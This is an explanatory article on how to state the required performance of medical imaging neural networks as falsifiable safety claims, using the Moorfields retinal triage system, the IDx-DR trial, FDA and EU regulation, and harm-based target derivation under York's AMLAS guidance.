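# Stating the required performance of a medical imaging neural network as a verifiable safety claim

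## From "suitably safe" to a claim that can be tested

A medical imaging neural network is a program that takes a scan or photograph of the body and outputs information a clinician can use, such as a likely diagnosis, the outline of a tumour, or a suggestion of how soon a doctor should see the patient. Its developers give it many images labelled with the right answers and adjust its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs closely match those answers, instead of writing rules for telling a healthy image from a diseased one. Such programs are now ordinary medical products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 devices that use artificial intelligence, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

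A network's behaviour comes from its training images, so nobody can establish that it is safe by reading its code. People have to test it, and first they have to say what the test is for. A regulator, hospital or designer usually starts by demanding that the network be suitably safe in the context it was designed for. Two people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the network meets that demand, without either making a mistake. To turn this demand into a claim that a test could show to be false, someone has to decide what to measure, on which patients, and what result is good enough.

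### A system that sorts retinal scans

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that the company DeepMind built with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The system analyses optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans. OCT resembles ultrasound but measures reflected near-infrared light instead of sound, and it produces a three-dimensional picture of the retina with detail down to about five thousandths of a millimetre. In the hospital's referral clinics, experts use these scans and the patient's history to decide how soon someone with suspected macular disease needs care. The macula is the central part of the retina, which people need for sharp colour vision.

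The system first uses a segmentation network to turn the raw scan into a map that labels every point with one of 15 classes, covering normal anatomy, signs of disease and flaws in the image. A classification network then takes only this map as input and outputs one of four referral suggestions: urgent, semi-urgent, routine, or observation only. It also outputs probabilities for several retinal diseases that a patient may have at the same time. The most urgent disease it detects determines the referral.

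De Fauw and colleagues split the work this way to handle variation between scanners separately from variation between diseases. If the map looks the same whichever machine took the scan, a hospital that buys a new type of scanner needs to retrain only the segmentation network. A clinician can also check the map to see what the recommendation is based on. The full system runs five trained copies of each network. Where part of a scan is too poor to identify the tissue, the five maps tend to differ, and the viewing software can show the clinician all of them. In the developers' own test, the system's referral decisions were about as accurate as those of the best retina specialists.

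### Harm, hazard and risk

ISO 14971, the international risk-management standard for medical devices, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

For the retinal system, the most important harm is lasting loss of sight. Urgent referrals are mainly for diseases in which abnormal blood vessels grow beneath the retina (choroidal neovascularisation), and a patient who waits too long for treatment can lose vision quickly. The hazard is a wrong recommendation, such as "observation only" for an eye with these vessels. The size of the risk depends on how often the system makes that error, how often nobody catches it, and how much sight the patient then loses, so an error rate alone does not measure the risk. A rare error that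 no one checks may do more harm than a common one that a specialist corrects the same afternoon. Unnecessary urgent referrals usually do less harm, but they worry patients and take appointments from people who need them.

A safety claim is a falsifiable statement that, in a stated setting, a system meets a stated level of performance relevant to harm. "The network flags at least 98% of the patients who need urgent referral at this hospital" comes much closer to meeting this definition than "The network is safe."

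One such claim is rarely enough to decide whether to use a system, so engineers in aviation, rail and other dangerous industries combine claims and evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. An assurance case is the same kind of argument about any property, such as usability or cost-effectiveness. Picardi and Habli (2019), in *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning*, wrote an assurance case for the Moorfields system using only the evidence its developers had published. They noted that there was no consensus on what properties a machine learning system must show before the public, clinicians or regulators should accept it. They also acknowledged that their case, which rests on how the system performed against clinical experts, does not directly address patient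 safety. A good score is evidence of safety only once someone has shown how the errors it measures affect patients.

### Counting right and wrong answers

To score a network, testers need a set of cases with answers they treat as correct. The method that supplies those answers is the reference standard. De Fauw and colleagues reviewed patients' records to determine the final diagnosis and the best referral, using what doctors had learnt after the first visit. Testers can build a standard like this only in retrospect, so clinicians don't have it on the day of the scan.

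Testers also separate development data, which developers use to build and tune the network, from test data, which are used only to measure its performance. A network can pick up quirks of the images it was tuned on, so it usually scores better on those images than on new ones. For the retinal system, the development data included 877 partly hand-labelled scans for the segmentation network and 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients for the classification network. Picardi and Habli also list 993 graded cases for validation, the checking that developers do while they are still tuning, so these are development data too. The main test data came from 997 other patients.

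A confusion matrix compares the network's answers with the reference standard and counts each combination. The table below shows an invented example of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom need urgent referral.

| | Needs urgent referral | Does not need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network flags as urgent | 98 | 90 | 188 |
| Network does not flag | 2 | 810 | 812 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients needing urgent referral whom the network flags, here 98 of 100, or 98%. Specificity is the share of patients not needing urgent referral whom it leaves unflagged, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Both start from the patient's true condition, which the clinician does not know, whereas predictive values start from the network's output. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who need urgent referral, 98 of 188, or about 52%. The negative predictive value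 is the share of unflagged patients who do not need it, 810 of 812, or about 99.8%.

Predictive values depend heavily on how common the disease is. Suppose the same network, with the same sensitivity and specificity, moves to a clinic where only 2% of patients need urgent referral. Among 10,000 patients there, it would flag 196 of the 200 urgent cases and 980 of the other 9,800. The positive predictive value falls to 196 out of 1,176, about 17%, so roughly five in six urgent flags would be false alarms. (This assumes that the urgent and non-urgent cases look much the same in both places, which they may not.)

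Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, can mislead even more. In the table it is 908 out of 1,000, or 90.8%. A program that never flagged anyone would score 90.0% on the same patients and miss every urgent case.

The real system has four possible answers, so its full confusion matrix has sixteen cells. Correct decisions lie on the diagonal, with underdiagnoses on one side and overdiagnoses on the other. The corner cell for urgent patients sent to "observation only" counts the worst mistakes. Reducing the four answers to "urgent" and "everything else" gives a table like the one above, but it hides some errors, such as a semi-urgent patient labelled routine.

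The counts also depend on a cut-off that people choose. A classifier of this kind produces a score for each patient, and the cut-off at which a score counts as positive is called the operating point. With a stricter cut-off and no other change, the invented network might flag only 90 of the 100 urgent patients and 27 of the other 900, which gives a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off across all cut-offs by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, which is one minus specificity. De Fauw and colleagues drew such a curve for urgent referrals against all others.

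The area under this curve (AUC) summarises it in one number, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen disease-free one. An AUC of 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. AUC is useful for comparing networks before choosing a cut-off. On its own it is a poor basis for a safety claim, because a clinic uses the network at one operating point and the AUC does not determine how many urgent patients the network misses there.

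### The legal wording

None of these terms sets a required value, and neither does the law. The central phrase in US law is "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. Under FDA regulations, there is reasonable assurance that a device is safe when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended and with adequate directions and warnings.

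The Congressional Research Service reports that most AI-enabled devices have fallen into the middle of the FDA's three risk classes and reached the American market through the 510(k) pathway. For this pathway, the FDA must determine that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed one in its intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing. This is closer to a testable claim because it names a comparator. But the required performance then depends on the older device, and how much difference still counts as "substantially equivalent" is again a matter of judgement.

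The EU's Medical Device Regulation is similarly general. Its general safety and performance requirements say that a device must be safe and effective and perform as its manufacturer intends, and that any remaining risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient, given the generally acknowledged state of the art. A required percentage would make little sense there, because the same text covers both bandages and heart valves.

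The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring numbers. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, but the Act leaves it to them to propose the thresholds and defend them as appropriate.

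These duties do not yet bind medical device makers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start of the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. This amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt (2026). Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) puts the delay for device makers at twelve months. The rules will cover a medical device that is an AI system, or uses one as a safety component, if the device needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. A retinal triage system would almost certainly need such an assessment, because the Medical Device Regulation places software that informs diagnosis in classes that require it.

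The Omnibus removed machinery from the list of products directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements but kept medical devices on it. Medical device makers will therefore have to comply with both the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation, with two qualifications. First, if a type of system was already on the market before the start date, the new duties don't apply to it until its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Second, the European Commission may limit the overlapping parts of the AI Act where the device rules already give equivalent protection. According to Mondaq, the Commission must set out the specifics by 2 August 2027, so the accuracy duty could in principle be narrower for medical devices by the time it starts to apply.

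### A sentence with four blanks

Researchers at the University of York have worked on the step between wording like this and a test. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Verification of the learned model*, a piece of the university's guidance, sets the objective of demonstrating that a learned model satisfies its defined safety requirements. It calls for evidence on all the defined operating scenarios in a defined operating environment, with test data that are separate from the learning data and cover enough of those scenarios. As a template with blanks to fill, the claim reads:

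> [The model] satisfies [a property], to [a required level], in [a defined operating environment].

Picardi and Habli sketch an argument pattern around a performance claim of much the same form. "Suitably safe in its designed context" has the basic structure of such a claim but gives almost none of the specifics.

A testable claim has to specify the version of the model, because "the network" could mean several things. The retinal system is a set of ten trained networks and a cut-off, and retraining its segmentation network for a new scanner produces a different model for the purposes of the claim. If the version isn't fixed, the developer can dismiss any bad result by saying that the current version is better. The Congressional Research Service notes that, under its rules, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time, whereas AI-enabled devices are expected to change over their lifecycle.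 A manufacturer may now file a predetermined change control plan, which states in advance what it will modify and how it will assess each modification.

The claim has to name a **property** that can be counted, and the unit it is counted in. For the retinal system, this might be sensitivity for urgent referral, counted per patient, or the share of all four-way referral decisions that are wrong. A system can do well on the second measure and badly on the first, so if the claim doesn't specify the property, the developer can pick the more flattering metric after seeing the results. The property also has to bear on harm. A claim about how crisp the edges in the tissue map look could be testable but have little to do with patients' sight.

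**The operating environment.** "Its designed context" should name the patients, scanners, staff and workflow. De Fauw and colleagues used scans from 37 scanners of two types at 32 Moorfields sites in and around London, and the patients had come to the hospital with symptoms that suggested macular disease. Picardi and Habli therefore limited their claims to that referral pathway. The limit matters because the network trained on one maker's scanner performed poorly on another's until the developers retrained part of it. If the claim didn't state an environment, a good result at Moorfields and a bad one elsewhere would both be relevant, but neither would settle whether the claim was true.

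**The required level.** The original demand specifies the level only as "suitably" safe. Testers could fix the model, the property and the environment, run a flawless study, and report a sensitivity of 93%, but without a required level they could not tell whether the model had passed.

With every blank filled, the demand might be that this version of the retinal system, at this cut-off, flags at least 98% of patients who need urgent referral, among adults referred to the hospital's clinics with suspected macular disease and scanned on the type of machine the system was trained for. If the system caught only 80 of 100 such patients, almost anyone would agree that the claim was false. They might still disagree about whether 98% was the right figure to require, which is more disputed than the other blanks. There are four main views of where the figure should come from.

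- **Accuracy:** the level is a score on test data, set either by how well clinicians do on the same task or by a threshold fixed in advance.
- **Tolerable harm:** the level follows from the injuries that errors could cause, and from how much of that injury is acceptable.
- **Failure probability:** the level is a ceiling on the chance that the system fails on the next patient, given the mix of patients and scans that the clinic expects.
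- **Results in clinical use:** the level applies to what happens to patients once staff are working with the system, and the network's own score is only part of the evidence.

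## Accuracy measured against clinicians or a preset threshold

Researchers who study diagnostic tests, and regulators in much of their work on devices, state the required performance as an accuracy figure. The developer specifies this figure in advance and then measures the network's accuracy on separate test data.

This approach has several advantages. Testers can often use archived scans with known diagnoses instead of following patients for years. A hospital can compare two products if their makers tested them for the same disease in the same way, and it can repeat the test on its own patients if it distrusts the maker. Because the required figure is set before the results are known, the developer can't adjust it to match the network's performance. The other views of the required level also need these measurements, since estimating how much harm a network's errors will do requires knowing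 how often it makes them.

### Three forms of target

An accuracy target can require the network to exceed a fixed threshold, to fall short of clinicians by no more than a stated margin (non-inferiority), or to outperform clinicians (superiority). Testers write each target as a pair of hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that the claim is false, and the network passes only if the data make it implausible.

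In the table below, N is the network's true sensitivity for urgent referral, the figure testers would get if they could examine every patient the claim covers. C is the clinicians' true sensitivity on the same patients, T is the threshold and m is the margin.

| Target | Null hypothesis | Claim | The network passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceed a threshold | N < T | N ≥ T | the whole confidence interval for N is above T |
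| Non-inferior to clinicians | N ≤ C − m | N > C − m | the whole interval for N − C is above −m |
| Superior to clinicians | N ≤ C | N > C | the whole interval for N − C is above zero |

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the test data by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. It makes the targets stricter than they look. The invented network in the previous section flagged 98 of 100 urgent patients, an observed sensitivity of 98%, but the interval around that result runs from about 93% to 99.8%. With so few urgent cases, the result is not enough evidence that the true sensitivity is at least 98%.

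A finding of "no significant difference" does not establish non-inferiority, though the two are easily confused. In an ordinary comparison, the null hypothesis is that the network and the clinicians perform equally, and a small enough study will fail to reject it even when the network is much worse. A non-inferiority test uses the null hypothesis that the network is worse by at least the margin, so a small study makes it harder for the network to pass.

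A claim of superiority needs no margin, but it may be stricter than safety requires. A hospital might reasonably want a network that only matches its clinicians' accuracy if the network can read a scan on the day the patient comes in.

### Choosing the margin

Suppose clinicians catch 95 of every 100 patients who need urgent referral, and the developer proposes a margin of five percentage points. A network with a true sensitivity just above 90% would then satisfy the claim, so the number of missed patients could rise from 5 in every 100 to almost 10. The developer can test for that margin with statistical methods, but whether it is acceptable to miss nearly twice as many urgent patients is a judgement about safety. It depends on how quickly those patients lose sight and whether anyone else will look at the scan.

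The acceptable margin below a specialist's accuracy also depends on what happens to patients without the network. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of patients with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. For someone who would otherwise have no examination, a network somewhat worse than a specialist could still be a large improvement. The same margin would be harder to defend in a clinic where a specialist already reads every scan.

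Developers have a financial incentive to choose a wider margin, because proving that a network meets it takes fewer test cases. Margins can also add up. If one network is allowed to be five percentage points less sensitive than clinicians, and the next five points less sensitive than the first, sensitivity could fall from 95% to about 85% even though both products passed. Comparing every new product with clinicians, or adding a fixed minimum, would prevent this.

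Sensitivity and specificity need separate margins. If a network misses ten more urgent patients than the clinicians do but raises ten fewer false alarms, its overall accuracy equals theirs, so a margin on overall accuracy would not reveal the extra missed patients.

### The retinal system against eight clinicians

De Fauw and colleagues compared their system with eight clinicians at Moorfields: four retina specialists with 11.5 to 21 years of experience, and four optometrists with specialist training and 2.5 to 15 years of experience. The clinicians gave referral decisions for the same 997 test patients, of whom 252 needed urgent referral, 230 semi-urgent, 266 routine, and 249 observation only.

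Each expert assessed every patient twice, at least a week apart. The first time they had only the OCT scan, as the system did. The second time they also had a photograph of the back of the eye, the patient's age, sex and ethnicity and, where available, a measure of eyesight and a short clinical summary.

With the scan alone, the system made the wrong referral for 55 patients, an error rate of 5.5%. The two best retina specialists had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%, and the other six experts did significantly worse than the system. The experts improved with the extra information. Five came close to the system's performance, but one retina specialist and two optometrists were still significantly worse. The system sent none of the 252 urgent patients to "observation only", but that sample is too small to show that it never would.

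De Fauw and colleagues concluded that the system's performance "reaches or exceeds that of experts". The evidence for "exceeds" is fairly good, at least for six of the experts when they had only the scan. "Reaches" is weaker as a formal claim because the researchers used a two-sided test for differences and stated no non-inferiority margin. Any expert with an error rate between 3.9% and 7.3% counted as not significantly different from the system, and this group included the two best specialists.

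A rough calculation from the published totals suggests that the system would have passed a fairly strict non-inferiority test. Compared with the best specialist, its error rate was 1.2 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from 3.3 points lower to 0.9 points higher. It would have met a margin of one point if the researchers had set one beforehand. (This treats the two sets of errors as independent. They came from the same patients, and an analysis that matched the answers patient by patient would probably give a narrower interval.)

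The researchers also excluded conditions with fewer than ten cases, scans they could not attach a diagnosis to, and scans too poor to interpret. The last exclusion removed only three cases from the test set, and a clinic would usually retake such scans. Excluding rare conditions matters more, because the measured error rate does not reflect how the system handles them.

### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR is a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. It analyses photographs of the retina and reports whether the patient has more than mild disease, without a clinician interpreting the images. Abràmoff and colleagues tested it against fixed thresholds in a trial that the system's manufacturer funded.

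Ten American primary care practices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy between January and July 2017. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic photographs and OCT scans of the same patients, and experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the images without seeing the system's output. An outside company locked the software before the trial and denied the manufacturer access to it until the results were final.

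| | Value in the null hypothesis | Stated target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

These results come from a statistical model. In the raw counts, the system flagged 173 of 198 patients with more than mild disease (87.4%) and did not flag 556 of 621 patients without it (89.5%). The model adjusted specificity because the trial began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar partway through to find enough cases.

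Abràmoff and colleagues say that the system exceeded its endpoints of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The whole confidence interval for specificity is above the target, which supports the claim whether it refers to the estimate or to the true value. The sensitivity estimate is also above its target, but the lower end of its interval is 81.8%. The formal test only ruled out a sensitivity below 75%, though someone who reads just the headline could easily think it showed a true sensitivity of at least 85%.

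The analysis covers 819 of the 900 participants. Eight did not complete all the procedures, 40 had no complete grading from the reading centre, and the system rejected the images of 33 as too poor to use. To test how much the 40 ungraded participants could change the results, the researchers assumed the system was wrong about all of them. Sensitivity fell to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%, and both intervals stayed above the values in the null hypotheses.

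That worst case leaves out the 33 patients with unusable images, ten of whom had more than mild disease. Counting those ten as missed would give a sensitivity of 173 out of 208, or about 83%. Whether they should count as missed depends on what the clinic does with patients whose images are unusable. The system has at worst delayed the ten diagnoses if staff send all these patients to an eye specialist, but it has missed them if staff send the patients home. Anyone making a claim about sensitivity therefore needs to specify what happens when the network produces no result.

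Partly because of these results, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI system it had authorised in any field of medicine. The system, now called LumineticsCore, reached the market through the FDA's De Novo route, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.

Later products have followed a similar pattern. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 trial of LumineticsGo, a version that works with a handheld camera, at eight primary care practices. The FDA gave input on the endpoints and statistical tests. The researchers publicly registered their endpoints and hypotheses on 29 March, 26 days after they began enrolling patients. This was a little late, because the value of such a plan comes from fixing it in advance. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care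 screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three prospective studies, in more than 1,200 patients, of a different product, AEYE-DS, which is also meant to detect more than mild disease.

A shared definition of disease makes such products easier to compare, but their accuracy figures also depend on the reference standard. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, where the human graders saw the same ordinary photographs as the software. In the trial, the graders saw stereoscopic images covering more than twice as much of the retina, so they could find disease that the software had little chance of detecting. Abràmoff and colleagues give this as one likely reason for the trial's lower sensitivity, along with less experienced photographers and a less selected group of patients.

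### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's most general statement on testing these products, the draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity for imaging devices as a whole. The agency expects each manufacturer to propose success criteria and justify them clinically, for example from the literature or earlier studies. The IDx-DR researchers discussed their endpoints with the FDA beforehand. When the agency authorises a new type of device through the De Novo route, it can also set special controls, which are requirements that apply to that type of device from then on.

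In the draft, the FDA recommends that manufacturers finish the study protocol and statistical plan before validation begins, including the hypotheses and the reasons for the sample size. It also recommends that they withhold the test data from the model's developers and not adjust the model after seeing the results.

Evaluators can decide whether a diagnostic device has passed by comparing one end of a confidence interval with a performance goal set in advance. The FDA generally does not accept a main analysis that relies on the point estimate alone. Under the confidence interval rule, the IDx-DR trial supports a sensitivity goal of 75% but not 85%. The FDA's draft guidance also calls for comparing the device, on the same patients or data, with a clinician, a validated device with the same intended use, or the standard of care. For software that helps clinicians read images, the main evidence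 usually comes from studies of clinicians working with and without it.

Manufacturers should also report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and equipment. A group needs to be large enough for a formal test only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. In the IDx-DR trial, Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of age, sex, race, ethnicity or site on sensitivity. But the trial had only 198 diseased patients across all those groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

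The FDA also suggests reporting how many cases the software rejects because of image quality, and repeating the analysis as if it had got all of them wrong. In the agency's example, two phone apps use the same model to detect a skin disease, but one rejects more photographs as low quality. Some of the rejected photographs may be good images of difficult cases, so the stricter app can look more accurate just because it avoids them.

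The draft dates from 7 January 2025, and its recommendations won't be binding even when the FDA finalises them. On 1 October 2026, the agency listed finalising the draft among its top guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

### Which clinicians set the benchmark

"As good as clinicians" can describe very different levels of performance. In the Moorfields comparison, a developer who used the optometrists as the benchmark could claim superiority on the scan-only test, while one who used the best retina specialist could claim only that the test found no significant difference. Both groups staff the hospital's virtual clinics, so neither choice would be unreasonable. The information given to the clinicians also matters. It is fair to compare the software with a clinician who has only the scan, but clinic patients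 would normally be seen by someone who also has the notes. Even with the notes, all eight experts agreed on only 63.5% of the cases.

The benchmark can also be too low. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, earlier studies found that ophthalmologists examining the retina directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% for diabetic retinopathy, measured against the trial's grading scale. A network that found only four in ten cases would exceed the first two figures. Few people would call it safe on that basis, particularly if patients skipped their next examination because of a negative result.

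Defenders of the accuracy view can reasonably reply that the claim should name its benchmark. It can specify who currently makes the decision at a given hospital and what information they have, and require the network to match them. A fixed threshold avoids the choice of clinicians, but someone still has to justify the number. Abràmoff and colleagues say that their thresholds of 85% and 82.5% reflected regulatory requirements and the number of patients they expected to enrol. Expected enrolment is a practical constraint on the study and has no bearing on how much missed disease patients should tolerate. Requiring a network both to match the relevant clinicians and to meet a fixed minimum would guard against a weak benchmark, though the minimum would still need justification.

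### Why an AUC target is not enough

Two networks can have the same AUC and still miss very different numbers of patients at the cut-off a clinic uses. Suppose two invented networks both have an AUC of 0.94, and a hospital sets each one so that it falsely flags 10% of the patients who don't need urgent referral. The first catches 98% of urgent patients at that setting. The second ranks most patients well but gives some urgent cases very low scores. It catches 90% when it falsely flags 2% of the others, and relaxing the cut-off until it falsely flags 10% brings it up to only about 91%. Out of every 100 urgent patients, the first network misses two and the second misses nine. (Both curves consist of two straight lines, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Real curves are smoother, but they can differ in the same way.)

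The solution is to choose the cut-off before the test and state the target performance at that cut-off, as the IDx-DR trial did. De Fauw and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.992 for urgent referral, but also marked their system's operating point on the ROC curve.

How developers choose the cut-off also matters. For the system's yes-or-no diagnoses, De Fauw and colleagues selected the setting with the highest average of sensitivity and specificity on their validation data. This rule weights sensitivity and specificity equally. The invented network from the previous section had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 90% at one cut-off, and 90% and 97% at a stricter one. The averages, 94% and 93.5%, are nearly equal, but the stricter cut-off misses eight more of every 100 urgent patients.

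### Equal error rates and unequal harm

An error rate doesn't measure how much harm the errors do, so De Fauw and colleagues asked their clinical experts to judge how serious each kind of wrong referral was and turned the judgements into penalty points.

For patients who need urgent referral, the points roughly equal the weeks of treatment delay. The maximum is 100, for a patient sent to "observation only", whom the hospital would not call back. The researchers set the points for other errors relative to these, and treated overdiagnosis as less harmful to the individual than underdiagnosis.

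The system had a lower average penalty than any of the eight experts. The average penalty is better evidence about safety than the error rate because it counts a dangerous mistake as worse than a harmless one. But the comparison somewhat favoured the system. Its developers had tuned its decisions on validation data partly to reduce the penalty, whereas they asked the experts only for a referral decision and a record of what they saw in the eye. When the developers tuned the system only to reduce the penalty, its score improved further.

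The IDx-DR results also show a gap between errors and harm, but here the overall sensitivity of 87% makes the system look more dangerous than it probably was for the patients in most immediate need of care. The system missed 25 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease, but only one of the 38 whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, and it flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form. The results were slightly worse when the graders also used OCT scans: they found 51 patients with sight-threatening disease, of whom the system had missed four.

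Accuracy targets can account for all this if each serious error has its own target, which is a clear improvement on a single error rate. For the retinal system, one target could limit how many urgent patients the system labels "observation only", and a looser one could limit unnecessary urgent referrals. But the figures would depend on a judgement about how much each error harms patients, as the penalty points did, and a hospital with a different waiting time for treatment could reasonably choose different figures.

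## Targets derived from the harm that errors could cause

The Moorfields researchers measured how often their system was wrong and then asked clinicians how much each kind of error would matter. Safety engineers work in the opposite order. They start with an injury they want to prevent, decide how often they could tolerate it, and work back to the highest error rate the network can have. This takes more work than matching a clinician's score, but anyone who doubts the figure can identify the step they reject.

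### From a hazard to a requirement on the network

Researchers at York developed a method for doing this with machine learning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out its six stages, which run alongside the network's development and produce its safety case. The first two stages produce the performance target, and the others deal with data, training, verification and deployment.

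Before stage 1, engineers study the whole system, which for the retinal clinic means the scanner, the network, the staff and the appointment book. They list the hazards, estimate the risks and write system safety requirements, including how much risk is acceptable. One such requirement might be that triage errors cause no more than 2 in every 10,000 patients to lose their sight. AMLAS starts from these requirements. If they are wrong, everything derived from them is wrong too, so Hawkins and colleagues list their correctness as an explicit assumption, which the safety case for the whole system has to support.

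In stage 1, the engineers decide how much of each requirement the network has to meet. They ask which wrong outputs could contribute to the hazard and what else might prevent the harm. If a clinician checks the output, the network may not need to be as accurate. The requirement doesn't yet include any machine learning metric. For example, it could be that triage must recognise urgent patients often enough to keep losses of sight within the limit, whether a network or a nurse does it.

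In stage 2, developers translate this into something they can measure on a network, such as sensitivity at a given cut-off. Domain experts then review the translation, or the developers simulate a system that only just meets the new requirements and check whether it is safe.

Hawkins and colleagues want at least two kinds of requirements. A performance requirement sets a level for a metric such as sensitivity. A robustness requirement covers the network's performance on inputs that differ somewhat from its training data, and they suggest writing it by listing the ways inputs can vary, such as patients' ethnicity or the limitations of a sensor. For the retinal system, the performance requirement might be a sensitivity of 98%, and the robustness requirement might be that it still reaches 98% on each approved scanner and on scans slightly blurred by eye movement.

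Hawkins and colleagues' main medical example is a system that screens X-ray images for cancer. Some of its safety requirements would specify true positive and false positive rates, taking into account how well human experts do the same task and how closely someone checks the output. Developers would also have to document the clinical pathway and the permitted types and settings of X-ray machine, because performance may vary between them. Hawkins and colleagues don't give figures for this example or explain how to calculate the rates.

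Hawkins and colleagues also acknowledge a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly want from a system and the explicit requirements that developers build and test against. The gap is wide here because the network takes over decisions from an accountable person who could interpret a vague instruction. A hospital can tell a retina specialist to hurry anyone who might lose sight by waiting, and trust the specialist to be more cautious with a patient who has only one working eye. A network that receives only the scan can't make that adjustment, and a sensitivity target gives that patient the same weight as any other urgent case. Hawkins and colleagues think it is very hard to write even a credible set of requirements, let alone a complete one, for a system in such an open setting.

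Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, give figures for an example, a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs. They start from the number of signs the car would pass in 1,000 miles and the number it could acceptably miss, which might come from a comparison with a careful and competent driver. The camera takes many frames of each sign, so the next step is to work out how many of them the network must get right for the car to stop comfortably. Their answer is 95% of frames within 80 metres of the sign. Because a needless stop can cause a rear-end collision, they also limit false detections to less than 1% of frames. They don't show the arithmetic behind either figure, so the example is more useful for showing the order of the steps than for justifying the 95%.

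### Practice in the NHS

Developers in England have a legal duty to assess risk, which is part of deriving a target from harm. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* lists two standards, DCB0129 for developers and DCB0160 for the organisations that adopt their products, and both require a risk assessment. But a developer can assess risks without using the results to set the network's performance target.

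Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) describe workshops with two manufacturers in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*. One makes software that acts as a second reader of mammograms, and the other makes software that predicts which patients are likely to need unplanned care. Both had targets for measures such as sensitivity or AUC, but neither had explicitly derived them from system safety requirements. Two companies are too few to show how common this is.

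The mammogram company told the researchers that a model that makes more accurate decisions is safer, but that overall safety depends on more than the model's metrics. Greater accuracy doesn't always mean greater safety, even for the model alone. At its stricter cut-off, the hypothetical network from the earlier sections is more accurate overall but misses five times as many urgent patients.

The partners in the University of York's *Safety Assurance FRamework for Machine Learning in the Healthcare Domain (SAFR)* project concluded that AMLAS was close enough to manufacturers' practice that healthcare needed only a supplement rather than its own method. That supplement is NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023. It recommends involving clinicians from the start, because engineers alone are unlikely to identify the hazards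 correctly. It also lists techniques for finding hazards, such as the Structured What If Technique, in which a team works through questions about what could go wrong. For the retinal clinic, the team might ask what would happen if a scan were filed under the wrong patient's name, or if staff stopped looking at scans the network hadn't flagged. Better sensitivity wouldn't help with the misfiled scan, but the clinic would need higher sensitivity if staff stopped looking at unflagged scans.

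NHS Digital also warns that a high-performing network can still be unsafe. A network can have an excellent overall score but miss rare variants of a disease that hardly appear in its data. Manufacturers should therefore justify their choice of metrics, including the balance between sensitivity and specificity, for the particular clinical use. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) proposes a way to preserve that justification. In its medical imaging example, the file that sets the sensitivity and specificity thresholds also records the reason for each threshold and the limit on remaining risk.

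### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A hospital sees 10,000 patients a year with suspected macular disease, and 10% of them need urgent referral. When the network misses one of these patients, later checks catch the mistake in time in half of cases. Of the patients whose missed diagnosis nobody catches, 20% lose sight that prompt treatment would have saved. The hospital tolerates at most two such losses a year, so the network has to satisfy:

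> 10,000 × 0.1 × (1 − sensitivity) × 0.5 × 0.2 ≤ 2

The left side simplifies to 100 × (1 − sensitivity), so the sensitivity must be at least 98%. At exactly 98%, the network misses 20 of the 1,000 urgent patients. Later checks catch ten of them, and two of the other ten lose sight. (A test that can confirm a sensitivity of 98% needs many more urgent cases than the 100 in the earlier table.)

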